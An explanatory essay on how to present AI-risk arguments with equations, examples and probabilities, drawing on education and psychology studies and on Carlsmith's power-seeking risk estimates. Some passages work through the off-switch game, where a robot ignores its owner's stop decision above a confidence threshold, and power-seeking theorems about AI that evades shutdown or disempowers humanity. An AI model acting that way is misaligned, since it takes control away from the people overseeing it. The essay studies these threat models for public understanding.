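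*Are All Domains the Same?* (Liu, Ji and Guo, 2026) combined 15 studies that compared presenting mathematics in one way with presenting it in several. Using several raised achievement by 0.29 standard deviations on average, enough to lift an average student above about 61 per cent of those who had only one. Adding words to the original presentation raised achievement by 0.43 standard deviations, while adding pictures did not help (−0.04). The estimate for adding algebra was 0.30, but its margin of error includes zero.

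Their result for probability and statistics, the area closest to most AI risk arguments, was 0.03. It comes from three studies and is too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. In one of the three, words with algebra worked better than tree diagrams with algebra. Liu and colleagues suggest that text presents the steps in order, while students have to work out the order from a tree diagram. If so, text would suit a chain of premises like Carlsmith's, where each step assumes the ones before it.

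### Does an example teach the rule?

Readers can fully understand an example without learning the general rule it illustrates. A reader who understands why a robot should let its owner stop the sale of a car may not see how the same reasoning applies to a robot that manages a power grid. Psychologists use the term "transfer" for applying a rule learned in one case to another that looks different, and transfer is notoriously hard to produce.

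In 2008, Jennifer Kaminski, Vladimir Sloutsky and Andrew Heckler reported in *Science* that concrete examples get in the way of applying a rule to a new situation. *The Disappearing "Advantages of Abstract Examples in Learning Math"* (Trninic, Kapur and Sinha, 2019) describes their experiment and the dispute that followed. Students learned a rule for combining three things, which works like addition on a clock with three hours. Some learned it from cups that were one-third full, two-thirds full or full. Combining two cups that are each two-thirds full, for instance, leaves one-third left over. Others learned the same rule from three meaningless shapes. All the students then played a supposed children's game with a ladybird, a vase and a book, after being told that it followed the same rule and seeing a few examples.

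Both groups had learned the rule about equally well, scoring 76 per cent with the cups and 80 per cent with the shapes. In the new game, the students who had learned from shapes scored 76 per cent, and those who had learned from cups scored 44 per cent. The researchers' university announced the result under the headline *Concrete Examples Don't Help Students Learn Math, Study Finds* (2008). The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported that students who saw only the abstract version also outperformed those who saw a mix of concrete and abstract versions. It quoted the researchers' conclusion that generic presentations, "such as traditional symbolic notation", may work better than a series of good examples.

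The abstract version in the main experiment was a set of shapes with a story about an archaeologist. It contained no equations or other traditional notation, so the experiment can't show that a policymaker would learn more from P(B | A) than from an example.

De Bock, Deprez and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in Belgium and added a new test (*Abstract or Concrete Examples in Learning Mathematics?*, 2011). The original test used a ladybird, a vase and a book that combine by arbitrary rules. These are hardly more concrete than three shapes, so the test may have favoured students who had practised with shapes. When the new test used slices of pizza, students who had learned from cups did better than those who had learned from shapes.

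Trninic and colleagues then fixed a flaw in the cup example. In the original, a full cup stood for zero, so adding it to another cup changed nothing, and two full cups made one full cup. They replaced it with an empty cup, which adds nothing to another cup, and gave every version the same cover story about a children's game. They tested 76 Swiss undergraduates, excluding students of mathematics or computer science, and added a test with a similar rule for five numbers, written as ordinary arithmetic.

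| Study | Learned from | New game with arbitrary objects | Pizza slices or tennis balls | Arithmetic with five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaminski and colleagues | Shapes | 76% | – | – |
| | Cups | 44% | – | – |
| De Bock and colleagues | Shapes | 75% | 73% | – |
| | Cups | 50% | 84% | – |
| Trninic and colleagues | Shapes | 78% | 90% | 70% |
| | Repaired cups | 73% | 95% | 78% |

The advantage of the shapes disappeared. Students also learned much more easily from the repaired cups, scoring 95 per cent against 70 with the shapes. On the new tasks the differences were small. The cups' lead on the tennis-ball task was statistically significant only before the researchers removed outliers, and their lead on the five-number task only afterwards. The researchers made two changes at once, so it isn't certain that the empty cup caused the change in results. In the 2020 journal version, they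 conclude that students did as well with improved concrete examples as with abstract ones, or better.

So a single bad detail can ruin an example. The full cup was vivid and familiar, but it failed because everything students knew about full cups contradicted the rule. Someone who chooses an example to explain a theorem has to check that what readers already know about the example agrees with the mathematics.

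Readers may also learn more from two examples than from one. In *Approaches to Foster Transfer of Formal Principles*, Schalk, Saalbach and Stern (2016) taught undergraduates propositional logic in several ways and tested them on unfamiliar kinds of problem. Students who compared two examples side by side did better than those who saw the same examples one after the other. Students who got a formula with a single example did surprisingly badly.

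This seems to conflict with Ott and colleagues, who found that text and a formula worked well together. Readers may tie a formula to the only example they have. Comparing two examples makes them look for what the two have in common. If so, a formula could help when paired with a general explanation but not with a single anecdote. Neither experiment tested this directly.

### From the example to the symbols

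Concreteness fading lets a teacher use both examples and symbols, starting with a concrete case and moving to the symbols in steps. A writer explaining the off-switch game could begin with the sale of the car, then restate the argument without the car. Whatever the robot proposes, the person lets it happen if it helps her and stops it if it doesn't, so she gets either the benefit or nothing. The last step shortens that sentence to E[max(U, 0)]. A reader who gives up at the symbols has still followed the argument.

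In *Concreteness fading in mathematic and science instruction*, Fyfe, McNeil and colleagues (2014) reviewed the research and recommended concreteness fading, which starts with concrete materials and moves to abstract ones. Learning and the Brain's *Concrete + Abstract = Math Learning* summarises an experiment with children. Pupils who had only abstract materials did worse on the early practice problems, and those who had only concrete materials scored lowest on transfer to new problems. Pupils who moved from concrete to abstract materials did well on both.

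The case for fading is weaker than it looks, though. McNeil and Fyfe, who reported in the title of their 2012 paper that fading promotes transfer, used Kaminski's materials without fixing the flaw in them. Moving away from an example helps more when the example is a bad one, so some of the benefit may have come from leaving the full-cup example behind. *Making "Concreteness Fading" More Concrete as a Theory of Instruction*, a later paper by researchers who favour the method, still had to clarify what "abstract", "concrete" and "fading" mean and propose hypotheses to test.

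The recent evidence does little to fill the gap. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Concrete-Representational-Abstract* (2025) covers a related classroom sequence, from objects to pictures to symbols, and reports an effect of 0.997 on a scale with a maximum of 1. But it pools single-case studies, which typically compare each pupil's work before and during the teaching. Such studies can show that pupils improved, but not that they learned more than they would have with another order. *From Tiles to Worksheet* (2024) is a qualitative study of how fading works when students learn to add vectors.

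Ambiguous terms also make the evidence harder to apply. *Towards a taxonomy of concreteness and abstraction in mathematics education* (2025) notes that "concrete" can mean familiar, tangible or specific, while "abstract" can mean meaningless, ideal or universal. A robot that sells a car is specific but not familiar, so studies in which children handle tiles don't show whether it would work as an example.

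Outside mathematics, *The Use of Concrete Examples Enhances the Learning of Abstract Concepts* (Newton, 2022) replicated an earlier finding that examples help people learn concepts from definitions. Learning a term like "instrumental convergence" is a similar task, but following a proof is rather different.

### Which AI arguments have which shape

Carlsmith's argument has the one-mention form, because each of its six probabilities enters the multiplication once. A reader who halves one of them halves the total. She can also work backwards from a total to a premise. If the other five probabilities multiply to 0.2 and she believes the total is 0.05, she must be putting the remaining premise at 0.25. This is no harder than finding the waiter's wage, so words should work at least as well as symbols, especially for readers who find the vertical bar in conditional probabilities as strange as the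 algebra students found the brackets in the lottery equation.

The calculation changes when a single doubt affects several premises. Suppose two premises both depend on how quickly people notice a misbehaving system. If people are slow, each premise has a 0.8 chance of being true, and if they are quick, each has a 0.2 chance. If slow and quick are equally likely, each premise has a 0.5 chance overall, and multiplying the two gives 0.25. The correct chance that both are true is 0.34, the average of 0.8 × 0.8 and 0.2 × 0.2. The speed of noticing enters the calculation twice, much like the price of the jeans, and a reader who handles the premises one at a time will make the same mistake. Counting cases in one imagined group, a format called natural frequencies, may make this easier to see.

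When a decision depends on a break-even point, the unknown appears twice in the problem. In the off-switch game, suppose the owner makes the wrong call one time in ten, and let p be the probability that the sale is good for her (+10 rather than −20). Waiting for her decision is worth 11p − 2, and selling at once is worth 30p − 20. The two are equal when p is 18/19, so the robot does better by ignoring her only if it is more than about 95 per cent sure that the sale is good for her. Hardly anyone could work that out in words. The currency problem also had the unknown on both sides, and 5 per cent of the algebra students solved it as a story, compared with 41 per cent as an equation.

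An author can state the 95 per cent threshold in a sentence, which is enough for most readers but doesn't let them put in their own numbers. An aide who thinks a heartbroken owner should count as −100 can't tell from the sentence how the threshold would change. If she can't read the equation either, she needs someone else to recalculate it.

Readers of the power-seeking theorems have to work out what carries over from Turner's game of candy, chocolate and a hug to a machine that faces shutdown. This is a problem of transfer rather than of finding an unknown. The game may mislead them because its argument depends on each choice lasting forever, while real candy is soon eaten and doesn't rule out a hug later. A choice that really is final, such as walking out through a door that locks behind you, would fit the theorems better. Following Schalk and colleagues, a writer might present two such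 cases side by side and ask readers what they share.

All of these students were working on problems with agreed answers. Nobody disputes, for example, that Roseanne's discount comes off the original price. A policymaker has to decide whether an AI system resembles the agent in a theorem, which people can dispute, and solving equations is poor practice for that decision. One student in Koedinger and colleagues' study turned the currency story into the wrong equation, calculated that the customer should exchange −7.33 dollars, and apparently saw nothing odd about a negative amount.

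## Do equations convince people who cannot read them?

The students who read Österholm's page of group theory understood less of it when it contained symbols, but they may still have thought more highly of the writer. A few researchers have studied that possibility by adding scientific-looking material to a text and asking readers what they think of the text. Others have counted how often scientists cite papers full of equations, which gives a rough idea of how many people read them.

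### An equation that meant nothing

Eriksson found in *The nonsense math effect* (2012) that meaningless equations can impress people. He had moved from pure mathematics to social science, where he thought some authors used mathematics to make their papers look more impressive. To test whether this works, he recruited 200 American adults through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. He asked for people with a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research, and offered them 50 cents for about five minutes' work.

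Each person read the abstracts of two well-cited papers, one on how the Meriam of Australia's Torres Strait share the food they catch and gather, and the other on how a criminal record affects black and white Americans looking for work. Eriksson added a sentence to one of the two abstracts, chosen at random. The sentence mentioned a mathematical model "to describe sequential effects" and included an equation full of subscripts, which he had adapted from a paper on reaction times. Neither original abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything else the symbols could stand for.

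Readers then rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. On average, they rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher than the one without. Half of the readers saw the equation in one abstract and half saw it in the other, so a difference in quality between the two papers can't explain the gap.

| Field of degree | People | Average gain from the equation | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
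| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −6 to 3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −6 to 12 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2 to 11 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5 to 22 |
| Everyone | 200 | 4.7 | 2 to 8 |

The last column is the 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from Eriksson's averages and standard deviations. The 16 people with medical degrees are too few to show whether the equation impressed them. The "other" group had the largest gain, but it had only 31 members, and the true figure could be as low as 5 points. The comparison between scientists and people from the humanities and social sciences is more reliable, because both groups were fairly large and only the humanities and social science group gave higher ratings when the equation was included. There is no separate figure for people with law degrees.

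The equation was at least as persuasive to people who had read more than 100 research reports as to those who had read between 10 and 100, so experience of reading research didn't make people less susceptible to it.

Eriksson suggests that people who lack mathematical skills can't tell when the mathematics is meaningless. He acknowledges that people choose their own degrees, so some other difference between the groups could be responsible. To support his explanation, he cites an earlier experiment in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of behaviour more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists.

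The effect is small compared with the differences between individuals, whose gains had a standard deviation of 21 points. Eriksson also measured perceived credibility rather than persuasion, since he asked how good the research was and not whether the Meriam share food as the abstract described. There appears to be no published direct replication, so the finding depends on one online experiment with one equation.

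AI systems that grade mathematics may have a similar weakness, which matters if an aide asks a chatbot to check a proof. *QEDBENCH* (2026) compared the scores that three AI models gave to proofs with how densely each proof was packed with mathematical symbols and commands. Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick gave slightly higher scores to denser proofs, with correlations of about 0.17 and 0.16, where 1 is a perfect correlation. GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such tendency. A correlation of 0.17 accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in scores, and some of the denser proofs may have been better.

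### The formula on the medicine

A better-known set of experiments has held up less well. *Blinded with science* (Tal and Wansink, 2014) reported that trivial graphs and formulas make advertisements more persuasive. In one experiment, people read a claim about how well a new drug worked. According to Mic's *Want to Change Someone's Mind?*, 67 per cent believed the claim when they saw only text, and 97 per cent when a simple graph repeated the same information.

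FoodNavigator's *Blinded by science?* (2014) reports another experiment, in which some of the 57 participants saw the drug's chemical formula and the others saw a description of it in words. Those who saw the formula expected the drug to work for 5.9 hours on average, compared with 3.8 hours for the others. A chemical formula names a substance and has no steps to follow, so this is only indirect evidence about equations.

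Wansink, a food psychologist at Cornell University, later became notorious for unreliable research. By October 2018, journals had issued 13 retractions and 15 corrections of his work, according to The Conversation's *Retraction of a journal article doesn't make its findings false*. *Blinded with science* had not been retracted in early March 2018, when Tal defended it in Discover's *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper Has Made Some Ironic Retractions* (2018). Tal said he had designed, run and analysed the study himself, and that another researcher had reanalysed one of the datasets and got the same results.

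Getting the same answer from the same data doesn't show that the effect would appear again with new people. Dragicevic and Jansen (2017), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, ran four replications with a total of 623 people. Text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less. The chart did seem to help people understand how well the drug worked, though probably only a little. If the same thing happened in the original experiment, some of the people who believed the graph may have understood the claim better and responded reasonably.

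Dragicevic and Jansen tested charts but did not repeat the formula experiment, so Eriksson's study is the main evidence that mathematics impresses people who can't read it. It is reasonable to expect some effect on readers without scientific training, but nobody knows how large it would be for a real equation in a policy paper.

### Papers that fewer people cite

Eriksson's readers had agreed to judge both abstracts, but scientists who can choose what to read seem to react to equations differently. Fawcett and Higginson (2012), in *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, counted the equations set on separate lines in 649 papers published in 1998 in three leading journals of ecology and evolution. They looked up how often other researchers had cited each paper by 2011. The papers averaged 0.43 equations per page, and the densest had more than 7.

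Fawcett and Higginson found that each additional equation per page in a paper's main text was associated with 28 per cent fewer citations. They also classified the citing papers as theoretical or non-theoretical by searching for the word "model" in their titles and abstracts, a method that was correct for 84.5 per cent of the 200 papers they checked by hand. Citations from non-theoretical papers were 35 per cent lower for each additional equation per page. These decreases multiply, so two additional equations per page would be associated with 58 per cent fewer such citations (0.65 × 0.65 is about 0.42).

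Theoretical papers did not cite equation-heavy papers less often, and there was some sign that they cited long ones more often. The overall drop in citations also appeared among the 247 papers that contained at least one equation, so it wasn't only due to biologists avoiding papers with any mathematics.

Equations in an appendix had no detectable effect on citations, but this result is uncertain, presumably because few papers provided much evidence about appendices. The confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer citations to 52 per cent more for each extra appendix equation per page.

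Fawcett and Higginson recall the physicist Stephen Hawking's remark in *A Brief History of Time* that someone told him each equation would halve the book's sales, though he still included one.

### What the critics said

Several scientists wrote to the journal to object. Chitnis and Smith (2012), in *Mathematical illiteracy impedes progress in biology*, pointed out that a citation doesn't show that anyone understood the paper. Researchers often cite a work in a long list just to show that they know the field. Fernandes (2012), in *No evidence that equations cause impeded communication among biologists*, gave the example of the paper that introduced BLAST, a widely used bioinformatics tool. That paper has few equations, all of them clear, and had 32,000 citations, yet biologists commonly confuse the values BLAST produces with a different statistic.

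This objection is correct and limits what the study can show about comprehension. Citations are better evidence of reach, since scientists are less likely to build on a paper they have never opened.

A second difficulty is that papers with many equations are usually papers about theory. Biologists may be less interested in theory however it is presented. Gibbons (2012), in *Do not throw equations out with the theory bathwater*, thinks this could be rational, because most proposed theories are probably wrong. He argues that citation counts can't separate a dislike of equations from a lack of interest in theory without a way to measure theoretical content other than counting equations.

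Gibbons also reran the analysis, allowing the effect to differ between journals. For *The American Naturalist*, which tends to publish more theory, he estimated that citations increased by a factor of 2.1 with each additional equation per page. Equations may therefore attract readers of some journals while putting off readers of others. Similarly, a formal argument about AI could do well on a forum for alignment researchers but badly in a committee office.

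The critics proposed teaching biologists more mathematics. Chitnis and Smith warned about the alternative by citing a model of immunity to malaria that Smith had helped develop, which was expressed entirely in analogies. They have not been able to turn it into a formal description, and they call it essentially useless for further scientific development. They also opposed moving equations to an appendix, because they thought authors would explain them less, reviewers would check them less and readers would make less effort to follow them.

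Fernandes called better training urgent. Fawcett and Higginson had already supported it, but noted that it could take years or decades to work. In their *Reply to Chitnis and Smith, Fernandes, Gibbons, and Kane* (2012), they said that communicating theory requires adding explanation rather than removing equations. Training is an even slower remedy for policymakers, who can be elected without the mathematics course that a university can require of its biology students.

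### Do physicists avoid equations too?

Physicists have the training that the critics wanted for biologists, so their citations can be used to test whether training removes the problem. In *Are physicists afraid of mathematics?*, Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas (2015) examined papers from the journal *Physical Review Letters*. They found that citation counts in both physics and biology varied too much to reliably blame mathematics for a lack of citations.

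Higginson and Fawcett (2016) replied in *Comment on 'Are physicists afraid of mathematics?'* that Kollmer and colleagues had judged the trend by looking at graphs. They ran a statistical analysis of the same data and found 6 per cent fewer citations for each extra equation per page, or 8 per cent among papers with fewer than 100 citations. They also estimated that 45 moderately cited, equation-heavy papers would have received 476 more citations, an increase of 17 per cent, with half as many equations per page. This estimate assumes that the equations caused the lower citation counts.

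A drop of 6 per cent is much smaller than the 22 per cent that the same kind of analysis gave for biology when it counted all equations together. That difference fits the idea that training helps, but even physicists seem to cite papers dense with equations slightly less. Fawcett's explanation, in Physics World's *Do physicists avoid reading papers with lots of equations?* (2016), is that even a distinguished professor needs time to work through a technical article and may skip one that takes too much effort. If he is right, a legislator who was excellent at mathematics might still put the report aside.

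Kollmer was not convinced, telling Physics World that correlations give no insight into causes and that the trend could arise because theoretical and experimental fields differ in size. Someone could settle the matter by giving similar readers the same paper with or without its equations and recording who keeps reading, but neither side ran that experiment.

### Difficult words

Complicated wording can make a text look clever, just as symbols can. In two experiments, *From Complexity to Clarity* (2024) had people read either simple or more complicated summaries of research. In both, the simpler summaries made the scientists seem less intelligent.

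The simpler summaries also made the scientists seem more credible and trustworthy in the first of these experiments, which used 5 pairs of summaries. With 20 pairs, the effect on credibility was marginal, and the effect on trust was not statistically significant. The 5 pairs were the ones that differed most in how common their words were, so readers may have noticed less contrast in the larger set.

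These results suggest separating perceived credibility into brilliance and trustworthiness. A senator may think that whoever wrote a difficult report must be brilliant without trusting that person any more. Trust is probably more useful than a reputation for brilliance to someone who wants to influence a vote.

### Why both effects can be real

Eriksson's result suggests that equations make people think more highly of a text, while Fawcett and Higginson's suggests that they reduce its readership. The two are compatible because they concern different decisions. Eriksson paid people to judge two paragraphs, whereas the biologists could choose from thousands of papers and ignore most of them. The biologists were also deciding whether to use a paper in their own research, and it is hard to use a model one can't follow.

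Suppose that 100 legislative aides receive a report on AI risk. If it contains no equations, 60 of them read it, and 30 recommend it to the member of Congress they work for. If it contains equations, only 40 read it, but they are more impressed, and 24 recommend it. The equations raise the share of readers who recommend the report from 50 to 60 per cent but reduce the total number of recommendations. An author who asked only the readers for feedback would conclude that the equations had helped.

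These numbers are invented, and different ones could favor the equations. The amount of mathematics probably matters too. Eriksson added one equation to a short abstract, whereas the densest papers in Fawcett and Higginson's sample had several on every page. One equation might impress readers without taking much of their time, but they might give up on a paper with thirty.

People who skip the equations can still be impressed by them. An aide might skip them but still recommend the report as an expert's work, which increases its influence without the aide having examined its argument.

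### Borrowing authority from symbols

Researchers are sometimes advised to add equations for effect. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) recounts how an experienced colleague told one of its authors, early in his PhD, that a paper needed more equations. The colleague was describing how reviewers behave, not approving of it, since even equations that are hard to decipher tend to convince them of a paper's technical depth.

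*Troubling Trends* uses the economist Paul Romer's word "mathiness" for writing that mixes formal and informal claims without making clear how they relate. In such writing, vague definitions can hide problems in the theory, and apparent technical depth can make a weak prose argument seem stronger.

An author writing about AI risk could easily print one of Turner and colleagues' theorems about optimal agents, follow it with claims about the AI systems of the next decade, and leave readers to assume that the theorem proves those claims. Every sentence might be true, but a reader who couldn't follow the theorem would have no way to tell that it doesn't prove them.

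The ethical objection is that such readers come to believe something for a reason unrelated to whether it is true. Eriksson's equation impressed people even though it was meaningless, so the same technique would work for a false conclusion. A company could use it just as easily to suggest that its AI system is safe.

The usual reply is that people rely on experts everywhere. Patients can't interpret their own scans, and airline passengers can't check the calculations used to design the wings. If authors could use only arguments their readers could verify, they could tell the public very little about medicine or climate. On this view, a legislator who defers to a theorem is acting like any sensible non-expert.

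Deferring to experts is often sensible, but a patient who trusts a surgeon can usually rely on more than the scan, such as the surgeon's licence, past results or a second opinion. An equation alone provides no such evidence, because anyone can type one. A legislator would have good reason to trust a proof that competent mathematicians have checked, and an author can say in an ordinary sentence that they have checked it. Whoever circulates a letter signed by experts is likewise openly asking for trust, and readers can find out who signed it and what they know.

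Legislators may have good reason to accept a theorem on mathematicians' advice, but they still have to ask who checked that it applies to real AI systems, and how.

An author who relies on readers not knowing what a decorative equation shows isn't being honest with them, so the equation can't be defended as an honest way to draw attention to the risk of human extinction. Readers who later discovered this would have good reason to doubt the rest of the report, including the sound parts.

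Equations can still be appropriate in a text for the public, and explaining them helps readers judge them. A legislator who understands Carlsmith's vertical bars is in a better position to dispute his numbers, and Eriksson's readers would have known to ignore his equation if he had explained it.

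## How should probabilities be presented?

To dispute Carlsmith's numbers, a legislator has to know how probabilities combine, and many legislators get the simplest case wrong. In the winter of 2021–22, pollsters asked 101 British members of Parliament for the chance of getting two heads in two coin tosses. The correct answer is 25 per cent, because half of all first tosses land heads and a second head follows half of those. The Royal Statistical Society's *New RSS survey tests statistical skills of MPs* reports that 52 per cent of the MPs answered correctly, while 32 per cent said the chance was 50 per cent.

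Ten years earlier, 40 per cent of 97 MPs had answered correctly. According to Savanta's *Poll of MPs on statistical skills* (2022), the later sample was representative by party and region, but both samples were small. Masters, in *Behind the numbers*, estimates that the true figure for all MPs was between 30 and 51 per cent in 2011 and between 41 and 61 per cent at the time of the later survey, so an improvement is likely but not certain.

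Members of the public did worse than MPs. In the Royal Statistical Society's *Heads or tails?* (2022), about one in four of 2,001 UK adults correctly chose 25 per cent, and two in five chose 50 per cent. Random guessing among the five figures offered to MPs in 2011 would have been right one time in five.

A conjunctive argument requires the same multiplication as the coin example, but with more steps and unequal probabilities. Carlsmith gives four of his six premises a probability above 50 per cent, so a reader who doesn't multiply could easily conclude that the whole argument is more likely than not.

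MPs found another question much harder. A virus test gives a positive result to one uninfected person in 1,000, and you have tested positive. How likely is it that you have the virus? Only 16 per cent of MPs, and 15 per cent of the public, correctly said that there wasn't enough information to know.

Suppose a virus test catches every infection but wrongly flags one uninfected person in 1,000, and 100,000 people take it. If one person in ten has the virus, there are 10,000 correct positives and 90 false ones, so a positive result is almost certainly right. If one person in 10,000 has it, there are 10 correct positives and about 100 false ones, so a positive result is probably wrong. Similarly, an official who hears that a safety test wrongly flags only one harmless AI system in 1,000 cannot tell from that figure alone how likely a flagged system is to be dangerous. That also depends on how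 common dangerous systems are and how many of them the test misses.

### Six premises in a thousand futures

In his original report, Carlsmith gave his premises probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 per cent, each on the assumption that the earlier premises are true. They multiply to 5.1 per cent, which he rounds to 5.

A writer can show the same calculation as a count of 1,000 imagined futures. In 650 of them, it becomes possible and affordable by 2070 to build the kind of AI system he describes. In 520 of those 650, there are strong incentives to build it. In 208 of those 520, safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive. The remaining premises reduce the 208 to 135, then 54, then 51.

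Counts also make two people's estimates easier to compare. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, to assess Carlsmith's premises. Carlsmith published their median answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023).

| Premise | Carlsmith | Futures left | Superforecasters | Futures left |
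|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 650 | 80% | 800 |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 520 | 90% | 720 |
| Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 208 | 58% | 418 |
| Some systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 135 | 25% | 104 |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 54 | 5% | 5 |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 51 | 40% | 2 |

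The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, so 418 of their futures remain after those premises, compared with 208 of his. But they were much more optimistic about what happens next. About one in eighty of their remaining futures ends with humanity disempowered, compared with about a quarter of his. A committee that wanted to understand the disagreement could therefore ask witnesses whether people would contain the damage, rather than how soon powerful AI will arrive.

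The last row differs from the others because whether a permanent loss of human power would be a catastrophe depends partly on a person's values. Carlsmith makes this point and is less inclined to defer to forecasters on this question. In the table, though, 95 and 40 per cent look like competing predictions.

The table also shows Carlsmith's views as of April 2021. When he raised his total a year later, he added notes to the report but did not change the six probabilities. Anyone who reprints the 51 futures should add that he later put the number above 100.

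### Does splitting an argument lower the total?

A common objection is that this method makes almost anything look unlikely. Suppose someone is reluctant to give any premise a probability above 90 per cent. Six premises at 90 per cent multiply to 53 per cent, and twelve multiply to 28 per cent. If the correct probability for each were 99 per cent, the results would be 94 and 89 per cent. A sceptic could therefore make a conclusion look doubtful just by dividing the argument into more steps. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

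Carlsmith also warns that people may fail to imagine what the world would be like if the earlier premises were true, and that the conclusion may be true even if one of the premises is false.

Counting futures helps with the failure of imagination. In the earlier example, two premises both depend on how quickly people notice a misbehaving system. Out of 1,000 futures, the first premise holds in 400 where people are slow to notice and 100 where they are quick. A reader can see from these counts that most of the remaining futures are slow ones, where the second premise is more likely to be true. The second premise holds in 340 of the 500, rather than the 250 expected if the two premises were independent.

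Carlsmith replies that using fewer steps is also risky, because a single broad premise can hide several things that all have to happen. To check his total, he rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He doesn't think this check removes much bias, since he had become used to thinking in six steps. He accepts that catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, so his total is a lower bound, and says he would add a percentage point or two for this.

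The superforecasters' median probabilities for the six premises multiply to 0.2 per cent, but the group's overall probability for all six was 1 per cent, five times as high. This gap may reflect the fallacy, but it could also arise when everyone's arithmetic is right, because multiplying the medians for each premise doesn't necessarily give the median of the forecasters' overall probabilities. Suppose three forecasters judge two premises. One gives them 20 and 90 per cent, another gives 90 and 20, and the third gives 20 and 20. Multiplying each forecaster's answers gives 18, 18 and 4 per cent, with a median of 18. The median for each premise is 20 per cent, and those medians multiply to 4 per cent.

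Another complaint is about which outcome the author breaks into steps. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that Carlsmith breaks down the path to catastrophe, when he could have broken down the path to a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If survival needs five things to go right and each has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before, the chance of survival is only 33 per cent. With this framing, the reluctance to assign high probabilities to each step would make the future look more dangerous than it is.

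*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that listing many separate routes to disaster has a similar effect. If ten independent routes each have a 5 per cent chance, the chance that at least one happens is 40 per cent. If each has a 1 per cent chance, it is just under 10 per cent. People who find 1 per cent and 5 per cent equally easy to believe could therefore end up with very different totals.

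An author's choice of steps can therefore affect the answer even when the multiplication is correct, and a reader who sees only the steps can't tell by how much. Good Judgment's survey included a sensible check, which asked forecasters whether the probability they got by multiplying differed from the one they would have given directly, and in which direction. A large difference means either a premise or the direct estimate needs another look.

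### What natural frequencies do for readers

The count of futures imitates natural frequencies, which psychologists have studied mostly using problems about medical tests. In 1995 Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave people a problem about breast cancer screening. In the version with probabilities, 1 per cent of women have cancer, 80 per cent of those test positive, and 9.6 per cent of women without cancer also test positive. Participants had to work out the probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer.

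In the version with natural frequencies, 10 of every 1,000 women have cancer. Of those 10, 8 test positive, and so do 95 of the 990 women without cancer. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive, or about 8 per cent, have cancer. Across problems of this kind, people gave the correct answer 16 per cent of the time with probabilities and 46 per cent of the time with natural frequencies.

The counts give the same information as the percentages but leave less to calculate. Someone given percentages has to multiply 80 per cent by 1 per cent and 9.6 per cent by 99 per cent before comparing the results. The counts already include the results of both multiplications.

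Later studies confirmed the advantage of natural frequencies but found lower scores. In *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, McDowell and Jacobs (2016) combined results from 30 papers and warned that many people still answer incorrectly with natural frequencies. Their full analysis, published in 2017, covers 35 papers and 9,611 participants. They estimate that 24 per cent of people answer a standard problem correctly with natural frequencies, compared with 4 per cent with conditional probabilities. Adding a diagram raises both figures by more than 20 percentage points.

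So about three people in four get the problem wrong even in the better format, natural frequencies. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) investigated why in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, and found that many participants had turned the counts back into probabilities and then struggled with them. Perhaps years of schooling had taught them that a proper calculation uses probabilities.

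Natural frequencies may help least the readers who struggle most with numbers. Chapman and Liu's *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (2009), a study of 342 college students, found that natural frequencies helped mainly those already good with numbers. Evidence from other studies is mixed, and McDowell and Jacobs's estimate for less numerate people is too imprecise to settle the question.

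One advantage of percentages is that they carry over to a group of any size. *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* reports that when a problem gave data about a group of one size and asked about a group of another size, people did better if the question asked for a probability than if it asked for a count. A report that uses counts should therefore keep the same total throughout. Describing one danger as 5 in 100 and another as 20 in 1,000 would make readers convert between group sizes unnecessarily.

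People can also learn by physically handling the cases. In *Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, participants who could move cards around reasoned better, even when the problem stated the probability of a single event. A workshop for legislative staff could try this with Carlsmith's premises by dealing out a hundred cards and removing some for each premise.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about arguments like Carlsmith's. The screening problem requires people to reason backwards from a test result to its cause, which is notoriously hard, while Carlsmith's argument only requires them to reason forwards from one premise to the next. The 20-point gain therefore doesn't predict how much his readers would benefit from counts, but counts could plausibly show them what each percentage is a percentage of. The "80 per cent" in his second premise means 520 of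 the 650 futures where the systems are possible, not 800 of the original 1,000.

### Only one future will happen

Doctors can take frequencies from women who have had a screening test. AI risk has no agreed reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases from which to take a frequency, because nobody can count civilisations that have built advanced AI. The 51 futures only restate Carlsmith's confidence as a frequency. As with frequencies that experts quote in court, readers need to know whether the figure comes from counting real cases.

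People who have studied the subject can differ widely. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 11 sceptics and a group of experts worried about AI. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.1 per cent, and the median worried expert at 25 per cent. That is 1 in 1,000 possible futures against 250 in 1,000. The participants were weighing the same arguments differently, whereas a gap like this in the screening test example would mean that someone had miscounted, and more data would settle it.

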